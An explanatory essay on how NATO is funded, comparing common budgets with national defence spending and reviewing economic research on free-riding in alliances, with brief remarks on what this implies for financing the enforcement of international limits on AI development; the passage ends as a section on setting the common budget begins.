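# NATO common funding and national defence spending targets, with their lessons for financing AI enforcement

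## How NATO is paid for

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Twelve states founded it in 1949 by signing the North Atlantic Treaty. Article 5, the treaty's central promise, commits members to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. NATO has a headquarters in Brussels, a command structure and some equipment of its own, but it cannot tax. Almost all the soldiers, aircraft and ships that would fight for it belong to the member states. The North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat and decisions need unanimous agreement, directs the alliance and approves its budgets.

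Economists would call NATO's protection a public good, meaning that the group cannot exclude any member from it and one member's use does not reduce what is available to the others. If American, British and German forces deter an attack on the alliance, Portugal is safer whether or not it paid for any of them, and its safety does not reduce Norway's. NATO's members have argued for decades about burden-sharing, which is how the costs of a collective task are divided among those who benefit from it, partly because each has a reason to rely on the others' spending.

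### The three channels

Money reaches collective defence through national contributions, common funding and joint funding.

National contributions are the forces and spending that each member provides from its own budget. When the Council agrees to mount an operation, members volunteer troops and equipment and cover the cost of what they send. In the example from NATO's funding guide, a country that makes a fighter jet available pays for it. Similarly, 28 countries supplied the roughly 4,600 troops in the Kosovo peacekeeping force and paid the running costs, according to *NATO's direct funding arrangements* (2024), a backgrounder from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). NATO calls this kind of support "indirect contributions", although it makes up by far the largest part of the effort.

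Common funding is money that all members pay into shared budgets under an agreed formula, based mainly on the size of each country's economy. There are three such budgets. The civil budget funds the headquarters, the military budget funds the command structure, and the NATO Security Investment Programme (NSIP) funds construction and shared systems that go beyond what any one member needs for its own defence. For example, the NSIP paid part of the $285 million cost of a depot at Powidz in Poland, which lets the alliance store munitions and equipment close to its eastern border before a crisis starts. Poland hosts the depot, but it would make little sense for Poland to pay for it alone, because it exists to receive other countries' forces.

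Joint funding sits between the two. A group of members pays for a shared programme, while NATO provides oversight and often a management agency. In January 2024 NATO's procurement agency announced that four members would together buy 1,000 Patriot air-defence missiles for $5.5 billion. That was more than all of that year's common funding, about $4.1 billion, although a missile contract and an annual budget are not quite comparable. The NATO Innovation Fund, a €1 billion venture capital fund for technologies with both civilian and military uses, is also jointly funded.

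bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, describes NATO's distinction between direct and indirect funding as less clear in practice than on paper, and SIPRI's examples support this. SIPRI lists the programme agency for NATO's airborne early warning aircraft as a joint arrangement, but the common military budget covers the operating costs of the force that flies them. NATO's missile defence system combines commonly funded assets with equipment that Germany, Romania, Spain, Turkey and the United States contribute voluntarily. Countries pay for their own deployments, but some of the costs of an operation qualify for common funding. The same project can therefore be paid for through several channels.

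### How large each channel is

National defence spending is far larger than all other NATO funding, but measuring the gap takes care because the published figures use different currencies and different years' prices.

NATO's common funding for 2026 is around €5.3 billion, according to *How much does the US contribute to NATO?* (2026) by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact. The most quoted total for national defence spending is $1.4 trillion in 2025, from expenditure tables that NATO (2025) based on data to June 2025. That figure is in constant 2021 prices and exchange rates, which strip out inflation so that readers can compare years. In current prices, the same tables give $1.588 trillion. Donmez (2026), in *NATO defense spending projected to top $1.8T in 2026*, reported later NATO figures, from July 2026, of $1.63 trillion for 2025 and more than $1.8 trillion for 2026.

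Those July totals, which put 2026 spending at $1.8 trillion, must be in current prices. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia, gives the 2026 figures in 2021 prices as $850 billion for the United States and about $634 billion for Europe and Canada, or roughly $1.48 trillion together.

Comparing euros with dollars requires an exchange rate. *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the €4.6 billion of common funding in 2025 at a little over $5.2 billion, which implies about $1.13 to the euro. At that rate, €5.3 billion is about $6.0 billion, and the ratios are as follows.

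| Common funding | Allied defence spending | Common funding as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2026: €5.3bn (about $6.0bn) | 2025: $1,405bn, in 2021 prices | 0.43% |
| 2026: €5.3bn (about $6.0bn) | 2025: $1,588bn, in current prices (June 2025 estimate) | 0.38% |
| 2025: €4.6bn (about $5.2bn) | 2025: $1,630bn, in current prices (July 2026 estimate) | 0.32% |
| 2026: €5.3bn (about $6.0bn) | 2026: $1,800bn, in current prices (July 2026 estimate) | 0.33% |

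The top row uses the two most widely quoted numbers, but it is the least defensible of the four because it compares 2026 money with 2021 money. Matching the years and the price basis gives about a third of one percent. SIPRI found a similar share, around 0.3 percent, when it compared the 2024 budgets with 2023 spending. A different exchange rate would barely matter, since the bottom row would be 0.35 percent at $1.20 to the euro. Growth in the pooled budgets won't change the share much soon either. The ceilings that members have agreed for 2027 allow up to €6.5 billion, as the UK Defence Journal reported.

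The table has no row for joint funding because the figures are not available outside NATO. SIPRI found that NATO publishes headline figures for the common budgets, but for jointly funded programmes it only occasionally announces individual purchases.

The $1.8 trillion is also a figure to treat with caution, because it includes everything that members spend on their armed forces, wherever those forces are and whatever they are for. An American carrier group in the Pacific counts in full. In Reuters' *Fact Check* on social media posts that treated the entire US defence budget as spending on NATO, Jamie Shea of the think tank Friends of Europe acknowledged that one could argue that everything the United States does in defence might benefit the alliance. That is an argument about deterrence rather than accounting, and the total is better read as an upper limit on what members spend towards collective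 defence.

### Why people speak of "NATO dues"

The United States pays 14.9 percent of NATO's common budgets in 2026, the same share as Germany, but accounts for roughly 60 percent of all defence spending by NATO members. Full Fact reports both figures. In public debate, people often use one to answer a question about the other.

At Davos in January 2026, President Trump claimed that before he took office the United States "was paying for virtually 100% of NATO". None of the figures support this. The American share of the common budgets seems to have peaked at 28.45 percent in 1997. The American share of total allied defence spending, in NATO's constant-price tables, was 73 percent in 2014 and has fallen since. When Full Fact asked the White House about the claim, a spokeswoman appeared to confirm that the president had meant total defence spending, but did not explain the 100% figure.

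(Even careful readers can slip here. Full Fact's page gives American spending as $980 billion and the allied total as $1.404 trillion. Dividing one by the other yields 70 percent, which is wrong, because the American figure is in current prices and the total is in 2021 prices. Full Fact's stated 60 percent is right.)

The word "dues" adds to the confusion between common funding and national defence spending. It suits a country's payment into the common budgets, which has a fixed percentage, a recipient and a yearly amount, but not the share of GDP that members have pledged to spend on defence (2 percent under the 2014 pledge, and 5 percent by 2035 under the 2025 Hague pledge). Both uses appeared within three weeks in the summer of 2026. In June the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told allies that America's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether other countries met their spending targets.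 CSIS took this as a potential reference to American payments into common funding, and Cook (2026), in *Hegseth appears out of step in criticisms of NATO allies*, reported the remark for the Associated Press in the same sense. In July, Quarshie (2026), in *Trump eyeing penalties on NATO allies not hitting defense dues*, used the word for the spending target.

Common funding and national defence spending targets are easy to confuse. Both are percentages that scale with the size of a country's economy, and NATO calls both "contributions", distinguished only as "direct" or "indirect". They also overlap in the accounts. NATO (2026) defines defence expenditure as payments that a national government makes to meet the needs of its own armed forces, those of other allies, or the alliance as a whole, and common funding falls under the last of these. A euro that Belgium pays into the common military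 budget therefore also counts towards Belgium's defence spending as a share of GDP, though common funding is a very small part of that share.

### Why a shortfall is not a debt

In 2024 Belgium spent about €7.9 billion on defence, or 1.29 percent of GDP. Meeting NATO's 2 percent target would have taken about €12.3 billion, some €4.4 billion more. Belgium did not owe the difference to NATO, the United States or anyone else. Had it met the target, the extra money would have stayed in its own budget, except for any part the government chose to send abroad as aid or pay into shared funds.

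NATO estimated in June 2025 that Belgian defence spending would rise by €4.9 billion that year to about €12.8 billion, which would bring it to 2 percent of GDP. The increase was larger than NATO's entire common funding that year for all 32 members, so it could not have been a payment of dues. Nor did Belgium have to make up for its shortfall in 2024. The percentage is calculated each year from that year's spending and GDP, so a country builds up no arrears, however many years it misses the target.

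A shortfall can still do harm. A country that spends 1.3 percent of GDP on defence when its allies spend 2 or 3 has fewer forces to offer, and the others may have to cover the gap or live with the risk. Complaints about burden-sharing are often fair, but the shortfall is not a debt that a country can settle by paying its allies. Belgium's allies could only press it to spend more on its own defence.

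A member could owe NATO money, and Hegseth's threat would come closer to creating such a debt than any missed spending target. If the United States withheld its full share of common funding in 2026, the shared budgets would be short by about €790 million. The United States would save less than a tenth of one percent of the $1.03 trillion it expects to spend on defence this year. The headquarters, the command structure and projects like the depot at Powidz in Poland would lose funding. Poland will spend an estimated 4.68 percent of GDP on defence in 2026, well above the American figure, so a cut meant to punish low spenders would hurt one of the highest.

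### What Article 3 asks of members

The legal basis for all this spending is Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty. It commits the parties, "separately and jointly", to maintain and develop their individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack through continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid. "Self-help" means that each country has to build up its own defences, and "mutual aid" means that they have to help one another do so. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) says that defence investments ensure that members can meet their individual and collective obligations under the article.

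The article specifies no amount of money, share of national income or list of forces, and it does not mention a common budget or how to divide one. It contains no procedure for judging whether a member is doing enough and no penalty for a member that is not. Apart from its provisions for the Council, the treaty contains almost nothing material about how NATO runs or funds itself, according to bpb. The Council and the members have filled this gap. The Council created the committees that manage the common budgets, and the members made political pledges to spend a share of their GDP on defence.

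Article 3 leaves members a lot of room to decide how much to spend on defence. Iceland has been a member from the beginning and has no armed forces. In 2014 Germany spent 1.16 percent of GDP on defence and the United States 3.71 percent, and the wording of Article 3 does not settle whether either figure was enough. One can reasonably say that Germany was failing in its duty of self-help, or that a country with Germany's army was plainly maintaining a capacity to resist attack. The percentage targets came to matter so much largely because the treaty sets no figure.

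In Article 5, too, the founders wrote a firm duty and left national governments to decide how much to contribute. The Dispatch's *NATO's Funding, Explained* notes that even if members invoke the article, each is responsible for its own response. SIPRI adds that members have no obligation to contribute forces to an operation, including one in collective defence. This flexibility probably made the treaty easier to sign for states as unequal as the United States and Luxembourg, but it also led to a long-running dispute about what the duties amount to.

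States that agreed to limit AI development would face the same choice about how to pay for enforcement, the work of detecting and stopping breaches. They could pool money for shared inspectors and monitoring equipment and split the bill by a formula. Or each could promise to police the companies and data centres on its own territory at its own expense, and they would then argue about whether everyone was doing enough. NATO does both, but more than 99 percent of the spending is outside its common budgets. It could rely so heavily on national spending because its members already had armies, or wanted them for their own reasons. A government might not pay for AI inspectors unless an agreement required it to.

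## Testing whether members free-ride

A NATO member can spend little on defence and still enjoy the protection its allies pay for. Economists call this free-riding, which means paying less than one's share of a common good because others will provide it anyway. In 1966 the American economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued that free-riding follows from ordinary national interest, though politicians tend to treat it as a failure of character. They argued that even a perfectly loyal small ally would spend a smaller share of its income on defence than a large one. Researchers have tested the claim on NATO's budgets ever since and still disagree about how far it holds.

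### The 1966 model

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) modelled a government that values both consumption, meaning everything its country could buy other than defence, and the alliance's total defence. They assumed that a unit of defence costs every member the same and that each government takes its allies' spending as given. They also treated defence as a pure public good, so a tank one ally buys protects the others as much as it protects its owner.

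Under these assumptions, an ally's defence spending works like a gift of income, which a country would normally spread over everything it wants. The country cannot turn its ally's tanks into hospitals, but it can cut its own defence budget and spend the money on hospitals. The more its allies spend on defence, the less it spends, until its own defence budget reaches zero.

A two-country example shows how this plays out. The larger country has an income of 100 and the smaller an income of 40. Each judges its situation by the same formula:

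(income − q)^0.95 × Q^0.05

Here q is the country's own defence spending and Q is the two countries' spending added together. The exponents represent tastes. With these ones, a country on its own would spend 5 percent of its income on defence, which is 5 for the larger and 2 for the smaller. In an alliance, a government does best when the last unit it spends on defence is worth as much to it as the same unit spent on anything else. That happens when 0.95 / (income − q) = 0.05 / Q. Since Q is the country's own spending plus its ally's, this rearranges to

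q = 0.05 × income − 0.95 × (ally's spending)

with zero as the floor.

Suppose the two sign a treaty and at first keep spending 5 and 2. When the smaller country applies the rule to an ally spending 5, it gets 2 − 4.75, which is negative, so it cuts its budget to zero. The larger country could have cut its own budget to 3.1 if its ally had kept spending 2, but with its ally at zero it returns to 5 under the rule, and neither country then has a reason to change. The outcome would be the same if the larger country cut its budget first, because the smaller one would still choose zero with its ally at 3.1. The smaller country cares about defence as much as the larger one does, relative to its income, but it stops spending because it already has two and a half times as much defence as it would have bought alone.

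The two countries split the cost unevenly and also end up with too little defence. For two more units, the larger country would give up to 1.67 of consumption and the smaller up to 0.70. Together that is 2.37, but the units cost only 2. Neither country buys them, because each would pay the full cost itself and counts only its own benefit. The efficient total is 7 units, where the two countries together value one more unit at exactly its cost.

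The total could reach 7 if the smaller country went back to spending 2, but it would have to give up 2 of consumption for an improvement it values at 0.70, so it has no reason to agree. If it instead paid about 30 percent of every unit above 5, and the larger country about 70 percent, each would choose a total of 7. The smaller would pay about 0.6 and the larger about 6.4, and both would be better off than before. Olson and Zeckhauser called this marginal cost sharing. They recommended it over American appeals to pay a "fair" share, which they thought were likely to be divisive because small allies were following their own interests, just as the United States was.

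In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, the "larger" ally is the one that places a higher absolute value on defence. This is usually because it has a higher income, but they noted that a country with long frontiers or on the enemy's border may value defence more than a richer country far away. If two allies had equal incomes, the one that felt more threatened would carry a disproportionate share. This matters because many later tests measure size by GDP alone.

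The example exaggerates free-riding. The smaller country contributes only if its income is at least 95 percent of the larger's. An alliance of 32 equal countries with incomes of 100 each would spend about 5.3 in total, when the efficient total is 160. No real alliance looks like that, and Olson and Zeckhauser suggested several reasons. A small country can raise its first few battalions cheaply. In a war for survival, governments may spend whatever they can regardless of what allies add. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew. Countries also keep armed forces for their own purposes.

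Still, a small member clearly has an incentive to free-ride. *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015) uses Denmark as an example. If Denmark had halved its military budget, NATO's total spending would have fallen by less than half a percent, and the United States could have made up the loss by raising its own spending by a little less than half a percent.

### What the 1960s data showed

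If the model is right, larger members should on average spend a larger percentage of national income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser checked this with 1964 figures for 14 members, leaving out Iceland, which would have ranked last in both economic size and defence burden. The United States had the largest economy and the highest defence burden, at 9.0 percent of gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP), while Luxembourg had the smallest economy and the lowest burden, at 1.7 percent.

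Olson and Zeckhauser measured the pattern in between with a rank correlation, which compares the order of countries on two lists and runs from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for opposite orders. The result was 0.490, and a correlation that strong would turn up by chance less than one time in twenty, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Figures for 1960 from another source gave 0.635. Because the large members also tended to be rich, Olson and Zeckhauser adjusted for income per head, and the relation held.

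Recomputing the 1964 correlation from their table shows that it depends heavily on individual countries. It falls to 0.36 without the United States, which is too weak to pass the same test with the 13 remaining countries, and rises to 0.73 without Portugal. Portugal ranked thirteenth in size but second in burden, at 7.7 percent of GNP, because it was fighting to hold its African colonies. That fighting contributed little to the defence of Europe, although Olson and Zeckhauser allowed that the extra troops might add to the alliance's total strength.

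Their most persuasive evidence came from a smaller budget, NATO's common infrastructure programme. This forerunner of today's Security Investment Programme paid for shared depots and pipelines. Members split each bill by negotiated percentages, so extra spending cost every member something, as in the 30–70 deal above. If members free-ride because each pays the whole cost of its own forces, they should do so less here. In 1960 the United States had 63 percent of the members' combined national income and 74 percent of their military spending, but paid 37 percent of the infrastructure programme. Norway had 0.5 percent of the income and 0.3 percent of the military spending, and paid 2.2 percent. Across all 14 members, the rank correlation between national income and the share of it spent on the programme was −0.538, meaning smaller members tended to pay a larger share of their income.

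Olson and Zeckhauser took the contrast as evidence of their mechanism, but there are other explanations, some of which they listed. The facilities stood in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency during construction, and eventually became the property of the host country. A small state could also buy some prestige cheaply by accepting a large share of a small bill. The contrast also conflicts with their own argument that small allies usually have the stronger bargaining position, since a large country that threatens to withhold its contribution would hurt itself most. If so, the small members should have bargained for low percentages, and they did not. The benefits to host countries probably explain a good deal of the contrast.

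Splitting a bill by formula does not guarantee that members pay it. For 97 members of the United Nations in 1961, Olson and Zeckhauser compared each member's contribution with its assessed quota. The rank correlation between GNP and the fraction of its quota a member paid was 0.404, so larger states were more likely to pay in full or to pay extra, even though states that fell short risked losing prestige and membership rights.

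### When defence also has private benefits

Portugal's colonial war shows a weakness in the assumption that alliance defence is a pure public good. Armed forces serve several purposes at once, and some of those purposes benefit only the country that pays. Olson and Zeckhauser treated this as a qualification to their theory. From the late 1970s, the economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors based a rival theory on it. In their joint-product model, the same spending produces both alliance-wide and national benefits.

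As Plümper and Neumayer recount the argument, how much allies can free-ride depends on the type of weapon. Nuclear missiles that deter an attack on Norway also deter one on Turkey, and covering another ally costs almost nothing. An armoured brigade in Norway protects Norway first and cannot defend Turkey at the same time. The more defence depends on conventional forces like the brigade, the less a country can rely on its allies, and the weaker the link between a country's size and its defence burden should become. In the late 1960s NATO moved from relying on massive nuclear retaliation to "flexible response", which gave conventional forces a larger role, so Sandler and his co-authors expected free-riding to shrink.

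The two-country example can include this. Suppose that half the value of defence comes from the total and half from a country's own forces, so that the formula becomes

(income − q)^0.95 × Q^0.025 × q^0.025

A country on its own would still spend 5 percent of its income on defence. In alliance, the larger country now spends about 4.5, which is 4.5 percent of its income, and the smaller spends about 1.2, which is 3.1 percent of its income, for a total of 5.7. The smaller country still relies on its ally, though far less than before. If all the value came from a country's own forces, both would spend 5 percent and neither would free-ride, but there would be little reason to have an alliance.

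Plümper and Neumayer report that Sandler and John Forbes repeated the rank correlation year by year in a 1980 paper. It fell from 0.319 in 1960 to 0.099 in 1975 and was no longer statistically significant after 1967, which fits the timing of the change in strategy. But Olson and Zeckhauser had calculated 0.635 for 1960, about twice Sandler and Forbes's figure for that year. Since a different dataset can change the result that much, a fall of 0.22 over fifteen years is weak evidence on its own. A regression by John Oneal and Paul Diehl, which covered 1950 to 1986 and controlled for Soviet spending and other factors, is stronger evidence for the same conclusion. The estimated effect of economic size on the defence burden dropped from 0.21 before 1968 to 0.05 afterwards, although it remained significant.

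Plümper and Neumayer argue that how far defence is a public good depends on how closely the allies' interests align, not on weapons technology. They reason that a country whose own territory is well protected risks less by going to war for an ally, so even "protective" weapons can make its promises more believable and benefit everyone. That seems right about promises, but a brigade can still be in only one place at a time.

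The ability to exclude an ally also matters outside NATO. *The likelihood of local allies free-riding* (Elias, 2017) examined 144 US requests to local partners in the Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan wars. The partners free-rode 45 percent of the time, and their likelihood of doing so depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit.

In the laboratory experiments reported in *Brothers in Arms* (2010), a working paper from the Munich research network CESifo, members of an alliance facing a common opponent also free-rode much less than self-interest alone would predict, even when they had no contact with each other. This solidarity could vanish quickly once the opponent was gone. Governments may behave differently from laboratory participants, but the result is a reason not to expect them to follow the reaction formula exactly.

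As Olson and Zeckhauser had already seen, the joint-product view has the awkward implication that quarrels between allies can increase the alliance's forces, because governments that distrust their neighbours keep bigger armies. With greater unity, NATO might have had fewer troops. In 1964 Turkey and Greece ranked fifth and ninth of the 14 in defence burden, despite being tenth and twelfth in size, and they had reasons to arm against each other as well as against the Soviet Union.

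### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Both models add up the allies' spending, so a unit from Luxembourg counts as much as a unit from the United States. Some kinds of protection work differently. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets the level that the lowest contributor provides. A chain of air-defence radars along a border is an example, because an attacker will fly through the gap. With a best-shot good, only the highest contribution counts. If one ally has developed a working interceptor, a second, worse one adds nothing.

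The same two countries, with incomes of 100 and 40 and the original formula, behave quite differently in the three cases.

| How protection adds up | Larger spends | Smaller spends | Protection for both | Efficient protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of contributions | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Best shot | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Free-riding doesn't work with a weakest-link good. If the smaller country cuts its spending, protection falls by the same amount, and its ally's money cannot make up the difference. The larger country has no reason to spend more than its ally, so the smaller country's spending sets the level for both. The 2 in the table is the highest level they can reach without help, but if each expects the other to spend less, they can settle at any lower level that both match.

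The remedy for a weakest link is aid. In the example, the larger country would gain by adding 0.55 to its own effort and paying for the same increase in the smaller country, as long as the smaller kept spending its own 2. That condition is essential, because a poorer ally given free equipment would be tempted to cut its own budget. It would be wrong to say that the smaller country spends too little relative to its income, since it already spends 5 percent and the larger only 2. Limits on AI development may be partly a weakest-link good, if a developer can move to whichever country inspects least.

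With a best-shot good, the smaller country does no harm by contributing nothing, because anything less than 5 would be wasted. The fair complaint is that it could help pay for a better interceptor than the larger country would build alone. It is also not certain that the larger country will be the supplier. With these numbers, an outcome in which the smaller supplies 2 and the larger relies on it is also stable, though only narrowly.

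NATO's nuclear deterrence depends mostly on the strongest member's contribution (a "best shot"), while a continuous air-defence line depends more on the weakest member's (a "weakest link"), and ammunition stocks roughly add up across members. A single test of whether members' total defence budgets respond to each other therefore averages over activities with different incentives.

### Later tests

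Plümper and Neumayer compared growth in military spending rather than its level, because the United States, with aircraft carriers and troops around the world, would have devoted more of its income to defence than Denmark even if NATO had never existed. If the United States raises its military budget by 3 percent in a year, for example, does Belgium raise its own by 3 percent, by 1 percent, or not at all?

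Their data cover 12 members from 1956 to 1988, excluding Iceland, Luxembourg and Spain. For each country, they estimated how its spending responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in years when it outpaced American growth. They controlled for economic growth, armed conflicts and several other influences. An ally's two responses would add up to 1 if it fully matched American increases, or fully matched Soviet increases that the United States had not matched. They classed any country with a sum below 1 as a free-rider. The table shows their main estimates, with the sums added.

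| Country | Response to US growth | Response to Soviet growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Greece | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Belgium | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
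| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| United Kingdom | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

Every country except Portugal falls short of the threshold of 1, so most allies free-rode by this definition. West Germany's result is uncertain, because it passes the threshold in one of the five alternative versions that Plümper and Neumayer ran, the one that leaves out the main years of the Vietnam war. The extent of free-riding was not meaningfully correlated with GDP, either with Portugal included (0.10) or without it (−0.12). With Portugal left out, allies that bordered a Warsaw Pact country, or lay within 150 miles of one by sea, free-rode less (a correlation of −0.72), and free-riding tended to increase with the distance from Moscow to an ally's capital.

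The result on geography comes from 11 countries, and Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union, is near the bottom of the table. A bigger problem is that Britain and France rank as the two worst free-riders, although in 1964 they had the third and fourth highest defence burdens in the alliance. Both gave up most of their empires during these decades, so their budgets had reason to grow slowly whatever the Soviet Union did. Plümper and Neumayer controlled for each country's initial level of spending, but they conceded that a test of growth can misjudge countries that started from very different positions. Their method removes the bias from the global commitments of the United States, but not the bias from these different starting positions.

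The finding on geography is also partly consistent with the 1966 theory. It counts against the claim that GDP determines how much an ally free-rides, but it fits Olson and Zeckhauser's more general claim that the burden falls on whoever values the defence most, because a government close to the Red Army had good reason to value it highly.

George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, used a different kind of test, a spatial panel. Such a model follows many countries over many years and relates each one's spending to a weighted total of its allies' spending. George and Sandler tried two sets of weights, one that counted neighbouring allies plus the United States and another that gave nearer allies more weight. If a country spends less when the weighted total rises, other influences being equal, the model records free-riding. They found it to be prevalent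 from 1968 to 2015 and in both of the shorter periods they examined, which began in 1991 and 1999. In estimates reaching back to 1950, distance between allies made a difference only after 1974. That is what the joint-product model would lead one to expect, because a nuclear umbrella covers near and distant allies alike, while conventional forces help the neighbours most. (The dating is loose. Plümper and Neumayer put the change in NATO's strategy in 1967, and George and Sandler put it in 1975.)

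Defence budgets also change gradually, because soldiers have contracts and ships can take a decade to build. If a model ignores this, its estimate of how a country responds to its allies' spending can include the effect of the country's own past budgets, and the model cannot show a response that builds up slowly. A country's response in any single year is therefore a poor guide to how much it free-rides in the long run.

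More recent studies have widened the measure of contributions or let the relationship change over time. Kim and Sandler (2024), in *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, added foreign aid and UN peacekeeping to military spending, arguing that these too reduce the conflicts that threaten members. *An expanded investigation of alliance security free riding* also counts global health and environmental spending, and treats Australia, Japan and South Korea as if they were members. A government with a small army and a large aid budget looks better on these broader measures, but it is debatable whether aid to a distant country protects a member such as Estonia.

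*Has the Free-Rider Problem Been Improved in NATO?* (Vo and Tran, 2025) tracked how strongly members' military budgets depended on one another and found an unusual shift in March 2014, when Russia took control of Crimea. *Net spills among NATO allies* applied a related technique to seven members between 1971 and 2022 and reported strong incentives to free-ride. Both measure connectedness, roughly how much an unexpected change in one country's budget helps to forecast another's. If all governments react to the same Russian threat, their budgets will move together even if none of them responds to the others' spending, so a change in connectedness is at best indirect evidence about free-riding.

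In his Dutch master's thesis, *European NATO Burden Sharing*, van Dam (2025) compared European defence spending from 1960 to 2024 with two benchmarks. The first is what governments spend when each acts alone, as with the 5 and 0 above. The second is a cooperative division in which each pays in proportion to its benefit, which would be 5 and 2 in the example. He found no stable long-run relationship between a country's share of GDP and its share of the defence burden.

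### Why a low share of GDP proves little

These researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by free-riding. Olson and Zeckhauser looked for small members carrying a lower burden. George and Sandler looked for countries that spend less when their allies spend more. Plümper and Neumayer tested whether countries matched the growth in the superpowers' spending, so a country that raised its budget by 2 percent when the United States raised its own by 3 could count as a free-rider. Applying George and Sandler's standard to Plümper and Neumayer's estimates identifies fewer free-riders. Eight of the 12 countries had a negative response to growth in American spending, and the response was clearly distinguishable from zero in only four of them (Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Turkey).

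Public debate usually relies on simpler evidence than these tests. *Defence burden sharing in Europe*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), calls Europe's lower defence spending per person and as a share of GDP an indication of free-riding. The figures can't support a much stronger claim, because spending can differ for other reasons. Denmark spent a smaller share of its income than the United States during the Cold War, but it also had smaller ambitions, neighbours in NATO and no fleet in the Pacific. Conscription can make an army look cheap in the budget, and West Germany's neighbours wanted limits on its forces because of its history.

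Defence spending as a share of GDP can also change while the defence budget stays the same. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, notes that the eurozone's GDP shrank by 6.2 percent in 2020. If a country spending 1.5 percent of GDP on defence had not changed its budget while its economy shrank by that much, the share would have risen to 1.6 percent.

A high share doesn't prove generosity either, as Portugal showed in 1964. Poland's 4.68 percent in 2026 strengthens NATO's eastern border, but Poland would have strong reasons to arm even if the alliance did not exist. *Measuring the Burden of Alliance Activities* (Hildebrandt 1990), from the American research institute RAND Corporation, proposes counting only the part of a country's spending that benefits its allies, and dividing it by the country's income plus whatever benefit it receives from their spending. In its example of a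 larger and a smaller country, if both spent 5 percent of income, the larger would have a burden of 4.9 percent and the smaller 4.4 percent, because the smaller receives more than it gives. But somebody has to estimate how much of each budget benefits allies, and governments would argue about those estimates as fiercely as they now argue about GDP.

Free-riding can also be measured by what members contribute rather than what they spend. *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia* (Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen, 2023) describes a period when debate focused on contributions and smaller allies did relatively well.

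Low spending may be part of an agreement. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride?* that if European allies seem to free-ride today, it is because they struck a bargain with the United States during the Cold War not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1964 West Germany spent 5.5 percent of GNP on defence, well below the American 9.0 percent, and Washington may have preferred that to a West Germany that spent more and had its own bomb. This argument is plausible for countries able to build nuclear weapons, but it explains much less about Belgium or Luxembourg.

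None of this settles what a fair contribution would be. Olson and Zeckhauser insisted that no moral conclusion follows from their model. They mentioned a Yale thesis by Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou that applied Britain's progressive income tax rates to NATO's members. By that standard, the larger European allies were paying too much, the United States about the right amount and the small allies too little. *Transcending Two Percent* criticises a uniform percentage because it ignores how poor or threatened a country is. A country can free-ride while paying more than a tax-like scale would require, or pay less than its fair share without free-riding.

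Showing that NATO membership lowers defence spending requires knowing what each country would have spent outside the alliance. Researchers at Vilnius University found it surprising that nobody in this literature had applied robust causal methods to that question. They plan to compare countries that joined NATO at different dates with those that had not yet joined, and to run a survey experiment in Lithuania. The comparison is difficult because countries do not join at random moments. Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, both because Russia had invaded Ukraine, and their defence budgets would very probably have risen even if they had not joined.

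## Setting a common budget and dividing the bill

A shared budget makes free-riding harder, because once members have agreed on a total and on each country's percentage of it, a government cannot quietly cut its payment and leave the others to make up the difference. But members first have to agree on both, and each affects the other, since a government that pays a large share of every extra euro has reason to want a smaller budget. NATO sets the total every year and revises the percentages every few years, and both decisions need the consent of all 32 members.

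### What qualifies for common money

A request must qualify for common funding under the "over and above" principle before members discuss its cost. According to NATO's 2024 accounts for its infrastructure fund (NSIP), the money is for requirements that one member could not reasonably be expected to bear alone. Norway would pay for a hangar for its own fighters, for example, but fuel storage for the allied aircraft that would reinforce Norway could qualify. Members also keep paying the military staff they send to NATO's commands, as SIPRI notes.

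Members can disagree about what the principle covers, and their decision determines who gets the money. In May 1993 they changed the criteria for funding the construction and restoration of facilities. According to a US Defense Department account in the Congressional Research Service's *NATO Common Funds Burdensharing* (2012), the change almost ended NATO funding for European allies' facilities while keeping full support for American needs at bases in Europe. The department considered this relatively advantageous for the United States.

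Eligibility for common funding can also depend on an organisation's legal status. In 2024 members were setting up a centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, for joint analysis and training with Ukraine. The centre, which would cost €4 million to €4.3 million a year to run, would qualify for common funding as soon as the Council activated it as part of NATO's command structure.

The civil budget funds the headquarters as well as offices in partner countries such as Ukraine. The military budget covers the command structure, NATO's operations, a surveillance force and the fleet of early-warning aircraft. Most of the NSIP's planned spending on approved projects goes to communications and information systems, followed by bases and fuel facilities.

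Governments pay for the three budgets from different accounts. In the United States, the civil contribution comes from the State Department, the military contribution from the Army's operating account, and the NSIP contribution from military construction funds. Congress can therefore cut one without cutting the others.

### From a military request to a ceiling

NATO's *The 2025-2029 Common Funding Resource Plan* (2024) contains unusually detailed figures for one annual round. The process runs as follows.

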